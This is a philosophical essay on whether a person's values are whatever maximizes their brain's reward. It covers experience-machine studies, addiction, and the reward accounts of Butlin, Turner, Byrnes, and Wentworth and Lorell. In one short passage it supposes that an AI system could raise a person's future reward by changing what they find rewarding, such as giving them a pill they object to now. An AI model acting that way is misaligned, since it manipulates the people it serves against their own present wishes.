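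The brain's reinforcement signals are partly hidden from the person who has them. Alice can tell that she is thirsty or disappointed, or that she enjoyed a meal, but she can't tell that a prediction error was 0.5 or which connections in her striatum have just become stronger. The signals reach the neurons that learn, so they are also open to interference in a way that a truly hidden tape is not. In Olds and Milner's experiment, the current strengthened whatever the rats did to get it, without the rats needing to understand the electrodes.

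The brain may also have no single number to write on a tape. Schultz and colleagues point out that an agent learning from one number may learn the wrong thing, such as approaching food when thirsty, because the number doesn't indicate which need was met. They suggest that other brain systems must identify the reward. Dudhabhate and Costa describe newer theories in which different dopamine neurons take part in several parallel predictions. We could combine these into one reward if the brain always traded them off at the same rate. But a thirsty animal will give up more food for water than one that has just drunk, so the combined reward would have to depend on the state of the body.

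That is not a serious obstacle, because the environment in a formal model already includes the agent's body. A tape can reward a drink according to how thirsty the animal is, as Keramati and Gutkin's formula does. The influence of goals is harder to accommodate. If an image becomes rewarding because someone has adopted it as a goal, we can't explain the goal by saying that the image was rewarding.

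We might avoid the circle by tracing goals back to earlier rewards. McDougle's participants presumably followed the instructions because they wanted payment or approval, and these may have acquired their value through earlier learning. We can't tell from the experiment whether every goal has such a history. If Alice's brain responded to news of the stranger's survival as it does to juice, that would be evidence that she had made the stranger's survival a goal. To find out whether she got that goal from earlier rewards, we would have to know how she came to care about strangers.

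## Where reward and endorsed values come apart

Even if all of Alice's goals grew out of earlier rewards, it would not follow that she values whatever gives her the most reward. The main objection to equating a person's values with internal reward, meaning the reward that the person's own brain generates, is a short argument:

1. If a person's values were whatever maximizes their internal reward, the person would endorse anything that raised it.
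2. On reflection, people reject some things that would raise it.
3. So a person's values are not whatever maximizes their internal reward.

The first premise is too strong, because people may not know what would raise their reward. A man who wants only to live as long as possible may refuse a vaccine because he thinks it is dangerous, and his refusal doesn't show that he values anything besides a long life. The premise should therefore cover only people who know how their reward would change. Our definition of endorsed values already assumes that people have the relevant facts.

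The premise should also be about total reward over a lifetime. Suppose an evening at the slot machine gives the compulsive gambler a reward of 5, followed by three days of debts and quarrels at −3 each. The total is −4, so he could regret the evening even if he valued only reward. With a daily discount factor of 0.5, the total on the evening itself would be about 2.4, which would explain why he went. A real counterexample would be something a person rejects despite knowing that it raises their total reward, with all later effects counted.

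Even then, whether the premise holds depends on what the reward is meant to do. If the reward represents what a person endorses, the premise follows directly. If it only causes behaviour, the objection fails, because a signal that causes everything Alice does would also cause her refusals. If it determines what is good for her, she may be wrong to refuse.

### Butlin's assessment of reward functions

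The proposal that reward functions are the values to promote comes from research on AI alignment, where many people hope to build systems that learn what humans value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says this research usually defines values as preferences, sometimes under the name of reward or utility. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes the research for rarely trying to define values at all. In *AI alignment and human reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin points out that people value things in several ways, and asks whether reward functions are the right values to promote.

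Butlin defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some social interactions have positive values in a normal human reward function, while injury and illness have negative ones. People must learn to value ice cream, books, sports and particular friends. The reward Butlin describes is internal and hidden, because people do not perceive the reward itself.

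One argument for the proposal is that innate values are the most fundamental, because a person learns all other values from them. If Alice had grown up elsewhere, she would love different books and different people, but her innate responses to food and company would be the same. This shows that her innate values give rise to her other values, but not that they matter most to her. A couple who met because they liked the same bar may care far more about each other than about the bar.

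Butlin's other reason is that a life with a lot of reward might be a good life. He requires that a life that scores highly by the chosen values should be good for the person living it. As a rough test, he uses a list of things philosophers often count as good in themselves, including pleasure, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement. If social rewards require real friends and relatives, a high-reward life would have good relationships, plenty of food and little physical suffering. Knowledge and achievement are the most likely to be missing, but some researchers claim that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would also involve acquiring knowledge and developing abilities.

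The first of Butlin's three doubts concerns the convention that the part of the brain that computes rewards belongs to the agent's environment. On this view, which Butlin attributes to Andrew Barto, brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life without any friends or food. The attractive life Butlin describes depends on counting the friend as the reward, rather than the signal the friend sets off.

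His second doubt is about pleasure. If pleasure is reward, then any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, even one spent in Nozick's experience machine. This doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several.

Finally, people may have no single reward function. The brain seems to use several systems to learn values, and these could have different reward functions. The reinforcement learning model may also be wrong for humans. Butlin cites Juechems and Summerfield, who ask in *Where does value come from?* how biological systems get a reward function.

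Butlin therefore sees some reason to expect that promoting human reward functions would lead to good lives, but he thinks too many questions are unsettled to be confident. His test also covers only what is good for the person, so it leaves out concerns for others that the person endorses, such as Alice's concern for the stranger.

### Cravings that people would rather not have

Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. The latter is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. Sotala uses the case to argue that choices alone don't define a person's values, and also describes an experiment with young children. Each child could point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they would get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats and so got only two. A reward fitted to their choices would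 rank two treats above five, although the children presumably wanted more treats.

The addict is a counterexample to reward only if we remove the drug's later harms. Suppose his supply is free and safe, and his internal reward averages 8 per day with the drug and 5 without it. If he is now happy to continue, he objected only to the side effects, and his reward matches his values. If he would still rather be rid of the craving, he knowingly prefers the lower total, which counts against hidden internal reward as a measure of his values.

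Some addicts crave a drug that they wish they didn't take. An addict like this counts against visible reward as a measure of human values only if he also enjoys the drug, since people can want something badly without liking it much. He doesn't count against a hidden reward that tracks the world, because such a reward could be 0 for every day on which he takes the drug.

Reward can cause a desire that conflicts with getting the most reward. As a defender of internal reward could point out, reinforcement may well have produced the addict's wish to stop, perhaps because his family praised him whenever he talked about quitting. But the averages of 8 and 5 already include any reward he gets from praise, and the drug still has the higher average.

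However, people don't always endorse their second-order desires. A woman brought up to think dancing is sinful may want to dance and wish she didn't want to. After reflection, she might keep the desire and give up the wish. We side with the addict's second-order desire because we expect it to survive reflection.

### The experience machine

Nozick's machine raises reward by replacing what a person perceives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which the machine gives the user any experiences they might want for the rest of their life. The user forgets having entered. Everyone else can enter too, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others.

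Suppose a person's reward, both felt and internal, would average 10 per day inside the experience machine and 6 outside. If the person knows this and refuses on reflection to enter, the refusal counts against both visible reward and hidden internal reward as accounts of what the person values. On Butlin's more attractive reading, the reward is the friend rather than the signal, so the machine may provide less reward than real life. The refusal also doesn't count against a hidden reward that tracks the world, because that reward would require real friendships and achievements.

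Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. They infer from people's refusals to enter it that contact with reality is good for us. The argument about reward doesn't need this inference, because a considered refusal would show that the person endorses something other than more reward, even if reality had no value in itself. But it does depend on whether people's refusals are considered.

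Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who responded, 66 (84%) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused had not accepted the terms of the scenario. Worrying that the machine will malfunction is one example of this. If all of these students (about 22) would otherwise have plugged in, 44 of the 79 (56%) would still have refused.

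Weijers attributes another 10% of the refusals to students who imagined things not in the scenario. Removing them too would lower the share to about 47%. But some of these students said the machine seemed unnatural, and its artificiality is one of Nozick's reasons for staying out.

### Testing for status quo bias

People may also refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a computer program, and then to choose between staying in the machine and returning to reality. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for three versions, which we can compare with Weijers's result for Nozick's scenario:

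| Choice | Life in reality | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter the machine | The participant's own | 84% |
| Whether to leave the machine | Not described | 54% |
| Whether to leave the machine | A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Whether to leave the machine | A prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% |

If people cared only about reality, they should have chosen it in every version. If they cared only about pleasure, the artist's life should have been more popular than an unknown one. De Brigard concludes that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. De Brigard's later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

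De Brigard's groups were small. Only three of 24 students chose the prison, and in groups of that size, the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. Basil Smith points out that leaving the machine would mean losing one's friends and home. Wanting to keep these can be rational, so preferring a familiar life is not necessarily a bias.

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, had argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. His later experiments allow a rough estimate of its effect. He started with Nozick's scenario and changed it in three stages:

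- Removing irrelevant details lowered the share choosing reality by 16 percentage points.
- Asking what a stranger should do, instead of the participant, lowered it by another 12 points.
- Adding that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine lowered it by 12 more, to about 45%.

The last change was aimed directly at status quo bias, and choosing for a stranger should also reduce it. The bias therefore accounts for between 12 and 24 of the 40 points. Weijers concludes that his final scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to well-being.

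The version about oneself is more relevant to endorsed values, because advice to a stranger leaves out the adviser's own commitments. In that version, with the irrelevant details removed, about 68% of students still chose reality. Some of them may have been biased towards the lives they had, but the result moderately supports the second premise.

In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asked how much the refusals depend on other people. He described a machine in which the user would meet only simulated people, and told participants to ignore the effects of their choice on others. Of 140 Americans, 58% thought it best for themselves to refuse. He told another 101 participants that their friends and relatives had entered their own machines and would never be in contact again. Only 32% of this group refused.

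A reward that tracks real friendships could represent both answers. Suppose real friendships are worth 5 per day to someone, the rest of reality is worth 1, and the machine's extra pleasures are worth 3. While the friends are outside the machine, staying outside is worth 6 and entering is worth 3. Once they have left, staying outside is worth 1, so entering is better.

### Two lives that feel the same

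Some philosophers avoid status quo bias by comparing two complete lives. Roger Crisp compares a life of love, courage and scientific discovery with a life of identical experiences inside a machine. Shelly Kagan compares a businessman whose family and colleagues love and respect him with one whose family and colleagues only pretend to. If the brain does the same things in both lives, visible reward is the same in both, and so is internal reward, so neither can represent a preference for the real life.

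In an experiment by Rowland, more than 90% of participants said that a stranger should choose a real life over one with equal pleasure in an experience machine. But Rowland didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this severely weakens the result.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that moral judgements influence these comparisons, because only the real life contributes anything to the world. This objection is serious if we want to know which life is better for the person living it, but much less serious for the argument about reward, because endorsed values can include moral ones. Someone who prefers the real life only because it helps other people still prefers something that internal reward leaves out.

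### When refusing is itself rewarding

Silverstein argues that pleasure still explains why people refuse the machine, because it shapes all our desires, including the desire to live in reality. *Reward Function Design*, an essay about the rewards that train learning systems, suggests how internal reward could play a similar role. It proposes that the brain's reward function takes some of a person's thoughts as inputs, and that this is how innate drives related to morality and self-image work. Alice's brain might then reward her for thinking of herself as someone who would never abandon her friends.

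Suppose this thought gives her a reward of 20 on the day she refuses the machine. The machine would have given her an extra 4 per day for forty years, or about 58,000. The reward for refusing may explain her choice, but she still turned down a far higher total. Guilt would not reduce the machine's total by much, because she would forget having entered it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a weaker version of Silverstein's claim is plausible, in which the immediate distress of plugging in explains part of the refusal. People avoid the dentist for similar reasons, even when going would benefit them, but on reflection they usually wish they had gone. Refusals of the machine would be poor evidence for the second premise if people later regretted them in the same way. But distress at the moment of choice would not explain why someone remained glad to have refused.

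### Choices and predicted happiness

People might also reject a rewarding option because they mispredict how it will feel. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels at the time. A man may buy a house for its garden and then find that he hates weeding. The garden had high decision utility but low experienced utility. His choice is weak evidence about whether he values anything besides pleasant experience, since he might have chosen differently if he had known.

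One way to deal with this problem is to compare people's choices with their own predictions of their well-being. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave survey respondents pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would give them greater well-being, such as happiness. In one pair, one job paid $80,000 a year, with reasonable hours and time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 but required work at unusual hours and left less time for sleep.

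Benjamin and colleagues found that people usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, but there were systematic exceptions. Misprediction alone can't explain these. A woman who says that the job with more sleep would make her happier, but that she would still take the higher salary, is choosing against her own prediction, whether or not it is correct. The researchers found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain choices even after they accounted for predicted well-being.

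These results count against visible reward if we identify it with felt happiness, but less against hidden internal reward, because the brain might reward status or control without making a person feel happier. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may not endorse them. Someone might choose the higher salary for its status and wish, on reflection, that status mattered less to her. If she chose it to pay for her children's education, she would be more likely to stand by her choice.

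Researchers could treat every choice that makes people less happy as a mistake. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists are instead misinterpreting what people want. One way to tell would be to see whether people still made the same choices after learning how each option would feel.

### Strangers and events after death

Alice's gift is evidence against the idea that visible reward captures her values, because she never learns what happened to the stranger. Hidden internal reward has the same weakness, since her brain can respond only to what she believes. Suppose a second charity sends no nets but hypnotizes its donors to feel certain they have saved a life and to forget the hypnosis. It might give Alice more internal reward than the real charity, because certainty is more satisfying than a 0.8 probability of having saved someone.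 If she still prefers the real charity, she prefers the option with less internal reward. A reward that depends on the stranger's survival would also rank the real charity higher.

The brain generates no reward after death. Suppose an old woman plants an avenue of oaks that will take sixty years to mature, and her lawyer finds a flaw in the trust that will care for them. She could spend a month in tedious meetings to correct it, or take a harmless drug that would make her forget the flaw and leave her just as satisfied. If she would choose the meetings, she cares about the trees and not only, as a defender of internal reward might say, about the satisfaction of planting them. As with the bodyguard, a hidden reward that tracks the world can continue after she dies.

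People do not always judge such cases consistently. When Weijers asked people without philosophical training whether an event they never experience could make their lives better or worse, they answered confidently, but their answers often contradicted their views on whether an unnoticed insult behind their back could harm them. But these answers concern what is good for a person, and the old woman need not plant the trees for her own benefit.

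### Pills that change what is rewarding

Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that gives people far more pleasant experiences without distorting their perception of the world. The share of participants who accepted rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. Many people therefore seem willing to accept more reward as long as they stay in touch with reality. If the large minority who refused the pill had thought carefully about it, their refusals are still evidence against maximizing visible reward.

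A different kind of pill would change what a person finds rewarding. Suppose Alice gets an internal reward of 4 for an hour of helping people and 0 for an hour of counting blades of grass. After taking the pill, she would get 0 for helping and 10 for counting. If she wants her brain to generate the most total reward over her lifetime, she should take the pill. If she wants the life that her present reward function scores highest, she should refuse, because the pill would lead her to spend her time counting grass, which that function scores at 0.

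"Maximizing internal reward" could mean either of these. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this kind of problem for AI systems whose actions can change the reward functions of the people they are supposed to help. Such a system might increase Alice's future reward by giving her the pill, although she would object to it now.

Using her present reward function avoids this mistake but fails in other cases. Frankfurt's addict might gladly take a pill that removed his craving, even if his internal reward then fell from 8 per day to 5. His present reward function favours the drug, so it gives him no reason to want the pill.

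| Pill | Choice with the highest future reward | Choice favoured by the present reward function | Choice the person endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes counting grass rewarding | Take it | Refuse it | Refuse it |
| Removes the craving for a drug | Refuse it | Refuse it | Take it |

Neither interpretation of internal reward gives the endorsed answer in both cases. A hidden reward that depends on the world can, but only if it has the right rule. If the rule gives Alice a reward of 10 for each stranger she helps, the first pill lowers her total. If it gives her 10 for each hour she spends doing whatever she currently finds rewarding, the pill raises her total. So moving the reward outside the brain doesn't help if the rule copies what the brain rewards.

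### Idealizing the reward

A defender of reward could respond to all these cases by defining a person's values as what would maximize their internal reward under better conditions than the actual ones. But it is hard to say what makes conditions better without assuming the values that the reward is supposed to explain.

Correcting factual errors is the least controversial improvement. If the gambler's brain rewards him for near misses as though they brought him closer to winning, we could calculate what it would reward if it registered the true odds. But correct information doesn't rule out the experience machine, which would still produce more reward than ordinary life even if the person knew exactly how it worked.

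We could therefore also exclude rewards from artificial stimulation. This would rule out Nozick's machine, but also an electrode that relieves severe depression. To exclude only the machine, we have to explain why it distorts a person's values and the electrode doesn't. The obvious explanation is that, on reflection, the depressed patient would accept the electrode, while the person who refuses the machine would still refuse it. But this explanation uses endorsement to decide which rewards count.

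Evolution might provide an independent standard. A reward would count only when it arises in the way natural selection favoured, such as from eating nutritious food or from the company of real friends. This standard is less circular because it excludes the machine without relying on what anyone endorses. But it may again differ from what Alice values. It may exclude the rewards of a friendship conducted entirely by letter, and it gives no reason to count her concern for strangers if that concern never helped her ancestors to reproduce.

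A third possibility is to define idealized reward as whatever the person would stand by after reflection, so that it matches endorsed values by definition. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that a reward function can encode many targets, including a person's instructions, informed preferences, well-being or values. An idealized reward defined this way would represent Alice's endorsed values, but we would still have to find out what they are, and her brain need not generate anything like this reward.

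The defender might accept this and argue that endorsement still depends on reward, because people learn to reflect through reinforcement. Perhaps Alice became a careful thinker because her teachers praised her for it, and she stops reflecting when a conclusion feels right. But how she learned to reflect doesn't determine what her conclusions are about. Similarly, a child may learn arithmetic for praise, but the answer to seven times eight doesn't depend on praise.

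The feeling that a conclusion is right creates a more difficult problem, because someone could manipulate it. Suppose a drug made every argument for entering the experience machine feel convincing. Alice might then reflect for weeks and endorse the machine. We would discount her answer, because the definition of endorsed values requires that nobody interfere with her thinking. But ordinary praise and education also affect which arguments people find convincing. We need a way to distinguish interference from help, and we can't use the size of the reward, because the drug and a good teacher may both make a conclusion more rewarding.

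## Reward as a cause of values or as evidence about them

A good teacher's praise could help form Alice's values by strengthening whatever she was thinking and doing when the praise came. Or she could learn from the praise about values she already has, by treating her pleasure in it as a sign of what she cares about. Both views distinguish her values from whatever brings the most reward, so both are compatible with her refusing the experience machine after careful thought.

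### Reward as a teacher

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues that learning from reward does not usually make the learner want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would give up a pizza that brought no reward for the reward without the pizza. Turner's main example of how learners turn out differently is an evening with friends:

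1. A man leaves work thinking that it would be fun to see his friends and that the pizza shop is nearby.
2. At the shop he orders and takes out his wallet at the till. He is hungry and there is a slice in front of him, so he takes a bite.
3. The taste triggers a reward in his brain.
4. A process called credit assignment picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward.
5. Those thoughts and decisions become more likely in similar situations. The next time he leaves work hungry, he is quicker to think of his friends and the shop.

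He was thinking about friends, a shop and a slice of pizza, so the reward strengthened those thoughts. If he had gone out thinking that pizza would activate his reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought instead, and after enough such evenings he could have come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen, but it happens most directly in someone who already acts for the sake of reward.

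A simple learning rule shows how reward affects the man's choices. Suppose he accepts an invitation with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a number that learning adjusts. Under REINFORCE, one of the algorithms that Turner's essay covers, a reward $r$ for accepting changes $\theta$ by
$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\,(1-p),$$
where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $\theta$ starts at 0, he accepts half the time. With a learning rate of 0.4, a reward of 1 raises $\theta$ to 0.2 and the probability to about 0.55. The reward scales the change in his tendency to accept invitations. His next choice depends on $\theta$, and he needs no estimate of $r$ to make it.

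Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of every algorithm of this kind, and he now claims, more cautiously, that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. He also says he holds his model weakly.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed the idea into a theory of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was working, describes values as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the resulting reward strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. The person ends up with a shard that favours spending time with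 friends.

This suggests how Alice could have come to care about strangers. As a child she helped people nearby, their smiles rewarded her, and her tendency to help spread to people she would never meet. The strangers don't have to reward her. But the same smiles could have taught her to help people in need, to help people who can thank her, or to seek out smiles, and only the first would lead her to give anonymously to someone overseas. Shard theory allows all three, so it needs a further account of generalization to predict which one a particular child will learn.

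### Why a clever learner might not want reward

Turner argues that training can favour agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured organisms with many descendants, yet people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. He adds that training favours whatever accompanies reward just as strongly as reward itself. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally.

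This shows that selection alone doesn't settle what the agent will want, but not that the agent is unlikely to want reward. If the designers later add red objects that bring no reward, further training will weaken the desire for them, while an agent that wants reward will need no correction. The more often the things that accompany reward change, the greater the advantage of wanting reward itself.

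Theorems also show that certain algorithms always end up with the policy that gets the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world had a reward of 1,000 and were ten steps away, a discount factor of 0.9 would give it a present value of about 349, and the agent would set off to get it. Turner points out that the theorems assume conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as the agent trying every action at least once. An AI that did this would soon destroy itself, and people don't have to sample every drug.

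People's existing values can also give them a reason to avoid rewards that would change those values. Someone who cares about dogs has a reason to refuse wireheading if she foresees that it would make her care about the stimulation instead and stop looking after dogs. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. It would also explain why Alice refuses the pill that makes counting grass rewarding. Frankfurt's addict is a more complicated case because his craving also comes from past reward, and it gives him a reason to refuse the pill that would remove it. On shard theory, he takes the pill if the influences formed by his family's praise are stronger than the craving when he decides.

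Turner concedes that people value reward to some extent. He expects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That is close to the choice he uses to define a reward optimizer. He can reply that most people wouldn't choose this way reliably, since many would refuse the pleasure of friendship without the friends. He also doubts that pleasure and reward prediction error are the same thing, and the evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately partly supports him.

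His essay mainly analyses agents that learn responses without a model of the world. He expects its main lessons to hold for agents that plan with a model, but says the values these agents acquire may depend heavily on how they learn. People plan, so an account of human values has to include planning.

### Desires as judgements of thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to understand future AI, believes that reward trains the part of the brain that judges plans. In *Big picture of motivation*, he divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and the striatum, and a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes largely fix the steering part, which contains innate reactions to things such as pain, hunger and tastes. Byrnes presents this account as his current view, not the consensus among neuroscientists.

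Suppose a woman is deciding how to spend her evening:

1. Her cortex produces a thought: "I'll go to the gym."
2. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors estimate what the thought will lead to, such as pain or a sweet taste. One of them estimates its valence, meaning how good or bad it is overall.
3. The steering part receives these estimates along with signals from the body. It usually accepts the estimated valence but can replace it.
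4. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can start to control her muscles. If it is low, her cortex drops the thought and produces another, such as "I'll go to the café instead."
5. Signals from the steering part then train the predictors to make better estimates, and train the cortex to produce thoughts with higher valence.

The predictor of valence is roughly a value function in the reinforcement learning sense, and a desire is a high valence that the predictor has learned to assign to an idea. The woman wants to go to the café because her past visits to cafés went well. She can want this without thinking about reward or knowing about her hypothalamus.

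The steering part's ability to replace an estimate would explain how the salt-deprived rats behaved. Their learned valence for salt is negative, but when another predictor forecasts a salty taste and the steering part detects that the body lacks salt, it replaces the negative valence with a positive one.

Some desires begin as means to something else. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while, reaching for the phone acquired a valence of its own, and he did it without knowing why. He doubts that the brain keeps a record of which valences belong to ends and which to means. If he is right, reading a person's value function directly would not solve the mountaineer's problem from earlier, because the function could assign as much value to packing for the summit as to standing on it.

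In Byrnes's account, pleasure-seeking is one learned desire among others. A person can form the idea of feeling good, and this idea can acquire a positive valence just as the idea of a café can. Byrnes therefore expects almost everyone to want more reward, other things being equal. But a person would want it no matter what they had to give up only if nothing else had ever acquired a positive valence.

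For instance, suppose the valence of a plan is the sum of the valences of the ideas in it. If feeling wonderful scores 2 and abandoning one's friends scores −6, entering the experience machine scores −4, so the person refuses. An addictive drug that would cost her those friends also scores −4 before she tries it. After the first dose, the reward trains her value function. If the drug itself now scores 9 instead of 2, the same plan scores 3, and she wants to take it again. She could have known all about the drug beforehand without craving it, because her value function changes in response to actual rewards rather than forecasts of them.

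The account also explains Alice's preference for the real charity over the one that hypnotizes its donors. She judges both plans with the value function she has now. The thought of a living stranger has a high valence and the thought of being fooled has a low one, even if she knows the hypnosis would feel better later. A planner that added up its own future rewards would choose the hypnosis.

It is less clear where in this system a person's values are. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that neither the reward of outcomes nor the expected value of actions fully accounts for them. Byrnes's account suggests one reason to agree, because in it a plan needs a valence only if it comes to mind. An honest cashier may never have thought of taking money from the till, and so may never have given the idea a low valence. Her honesty would then consist partly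 in which thoughts her cortex produces.

We also can't separate endorsed desires from unwelcome ones by which part of the brain they come from. A hunger striker may feel that the desire to eat comes from innate drives and the desire for freedom from a higher faculty. Byrnes rejects the idea that this division matches the two parts of the brain, because both desires depend on the learning part and the steering part working together.

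### Reward as evidence

People often talk as if they could be wrong about their values. Someone takes up sailing, finds it dull, and says that she only thought she wanted to sail. John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks seriously in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). The woman's belief about her values turned out to be false, whereas a tendency to go sailing can weaken but can't be false. Wentworth and Lorell use "values" to mean a structure in the mind that is distinct from what a person says, chooses or enjoys at the moment.

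If people learn about their values, they must have evidence about them. But it is hard to see how facts about the world could be that evidence, since an agent could in principle pursue any aim in the same world. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward bridges this gap because the brain treats its rewards as data about the person's values and updates its beliefs about those values as it does any other belief.

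Their example is a person eating escamoles, a Mexican dish:

1. The taste is rewarding, so the diner concludes that escamoles are good.
2. Somebody mentions that they are ant larvae. The diner imagines them squirming and feels disgust, a negative reward, and lowers the estimate.
3. Somebody else says that they are very healthy. The diner already believes that health is valuable, so the estimate rises again with no new reward at all.
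4. On reflection, the diner realizes that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about values, and the diner partly reverses the earlier reduction.

The last step is an example of explaining away, in which learning of one cause for an observation makes another cause less likely. Suppose the diner starts with a probability of 0.3 that eating insects goes against their values, and 0.2 that they have the automatic aversion. Either would cause disgust, and nothing else would. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If the diner feels disgust, they should raise the probability that eating insects goes against their values to 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68. But if they then become sure that they have the aversion, the probability returns to 0.3, because the aversion would have caused disgust whatever their values were.

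The same reasoning applies to tampering with the reward signal. In a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television whose picture suddenly turns half blue. A viewer who knows how televisions fail will blame the set rather than conclude that the object on the screen has turned blue. Similarly, someone who knows what drugs do can attribute the rush to the drug and leave their view of their own values unchanged.

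On Turner's account, by contrast, what the drug strengthens need not depend on what the user believes about it. The two accounts can therefore disagree about a person who takes a drug and knows exactly why it feels good, and addicts seem to show that each account is partly right. Many are certain that the drug has distorted their desires, as we would expect on the evidence account, but still crave it. The diner may also still feel disgust after discounting it. Reward could both train what a person wants and be evidence they use to form beliefs about their values.

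### What makes the estimated values real

If people estimate their values, there should be something for the estimates to be about. Wentworth and Lorell answer with the example of a squirgle, an imaginary object that a computer has drawn for a video. The squirgle exists nowhere else, but viewers can recognize it from one scene to the next, discover a scratch on it, and predict that the scratch will still be there later. It is real to the extent that the pictures are easier to describe as showing a single object. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that we can describe the brain's rewards more briefly as the products of a consistent valuation.

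Suppose listing 1,000 of a woman's rewards takes 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits in all. If describing her values takes 500 bits, and correcting the predictions from that description takes 4 bits per reward, the total falls to 4,500 bits. If no such description shortened the list, she would have no values in this sense. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, so their view includes a claim about the brain that could turn out to be false.

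The same method distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Suppose the woman has a child halfway through the list. Using one valuation for the years before the birth and another for the years after would take 1,000 bits. If corrections then took only 2 bits per reward, the total would be 3,000 bits. That is shorter than the description with a single valuation, so her values changed. A man might instead think he values power until he has to mistreat somebody to get it. If doing so would have bothered him just as much at any earlier time, a second valuation would not shorten the description, and he has only discovered what his values already were.

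Description length gives the wrong answer for long addictions, though. If a man takes heroin every day for ten years, two valuations may describe his rewards much better than one, just as they do for the mother. Wentworth and Lorell count pregnancy as a change in values and a drug rush as a corrupted signal, but both work by changing the body's chemistry. One commenter on the sequel proposes that people learn a sense of which changes are legitimate, and so accept puberty but reject heroin addiction. That may be true, but then the rewards alone don't determine what a person values, because the answer also depends on this sense of legitimacy.

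Another comment, apparently by Byrnes, questions whether people discover that a drug has corrupted their rewards. Some users simply say that the drug is wonderful. On this view, the idea of the drug and the idea of oneself taking it each have a valence. If both are positive, the person says, "I want it." If the drug seems good but taking it seems bad, perhaps for social reasons, the person describes the craving as an intrusion. Reward would then also produce the judgement that a signal is unreliable. Wentworth and Lorell could accept that the judgement arises this way and still ask whether it is correct, but they would need a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the same rewards.

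### The evidence account and the hidden tape

On both accounts a person can be uncertain about what is valuable, but if the reward tape is hidden, Alice cannot learn from anything she perceives which events it rewards. If felt rewards are evidence, her experience also gives her evidence about what is valuable. We can combine the accounts by keeping the tape hidden and adding to her observations a feeling that depends partly on what the tape rewards. Alice would then resemble Everitt and Hutter's agent, described earlier, which learns its true utility function from the rewards it receives. Wentworth and Lorell regard that agent as an idealized version of their own proposal.

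Suppose Alice thinks the tape is equally likely to reward helping people or being admired. She makes an anonymous gift and feels a warm glow. If the probability of a glow is 0.8 when the tape rewards helping and 0.4 when it rewards admiration, her probability that it rewards helping rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

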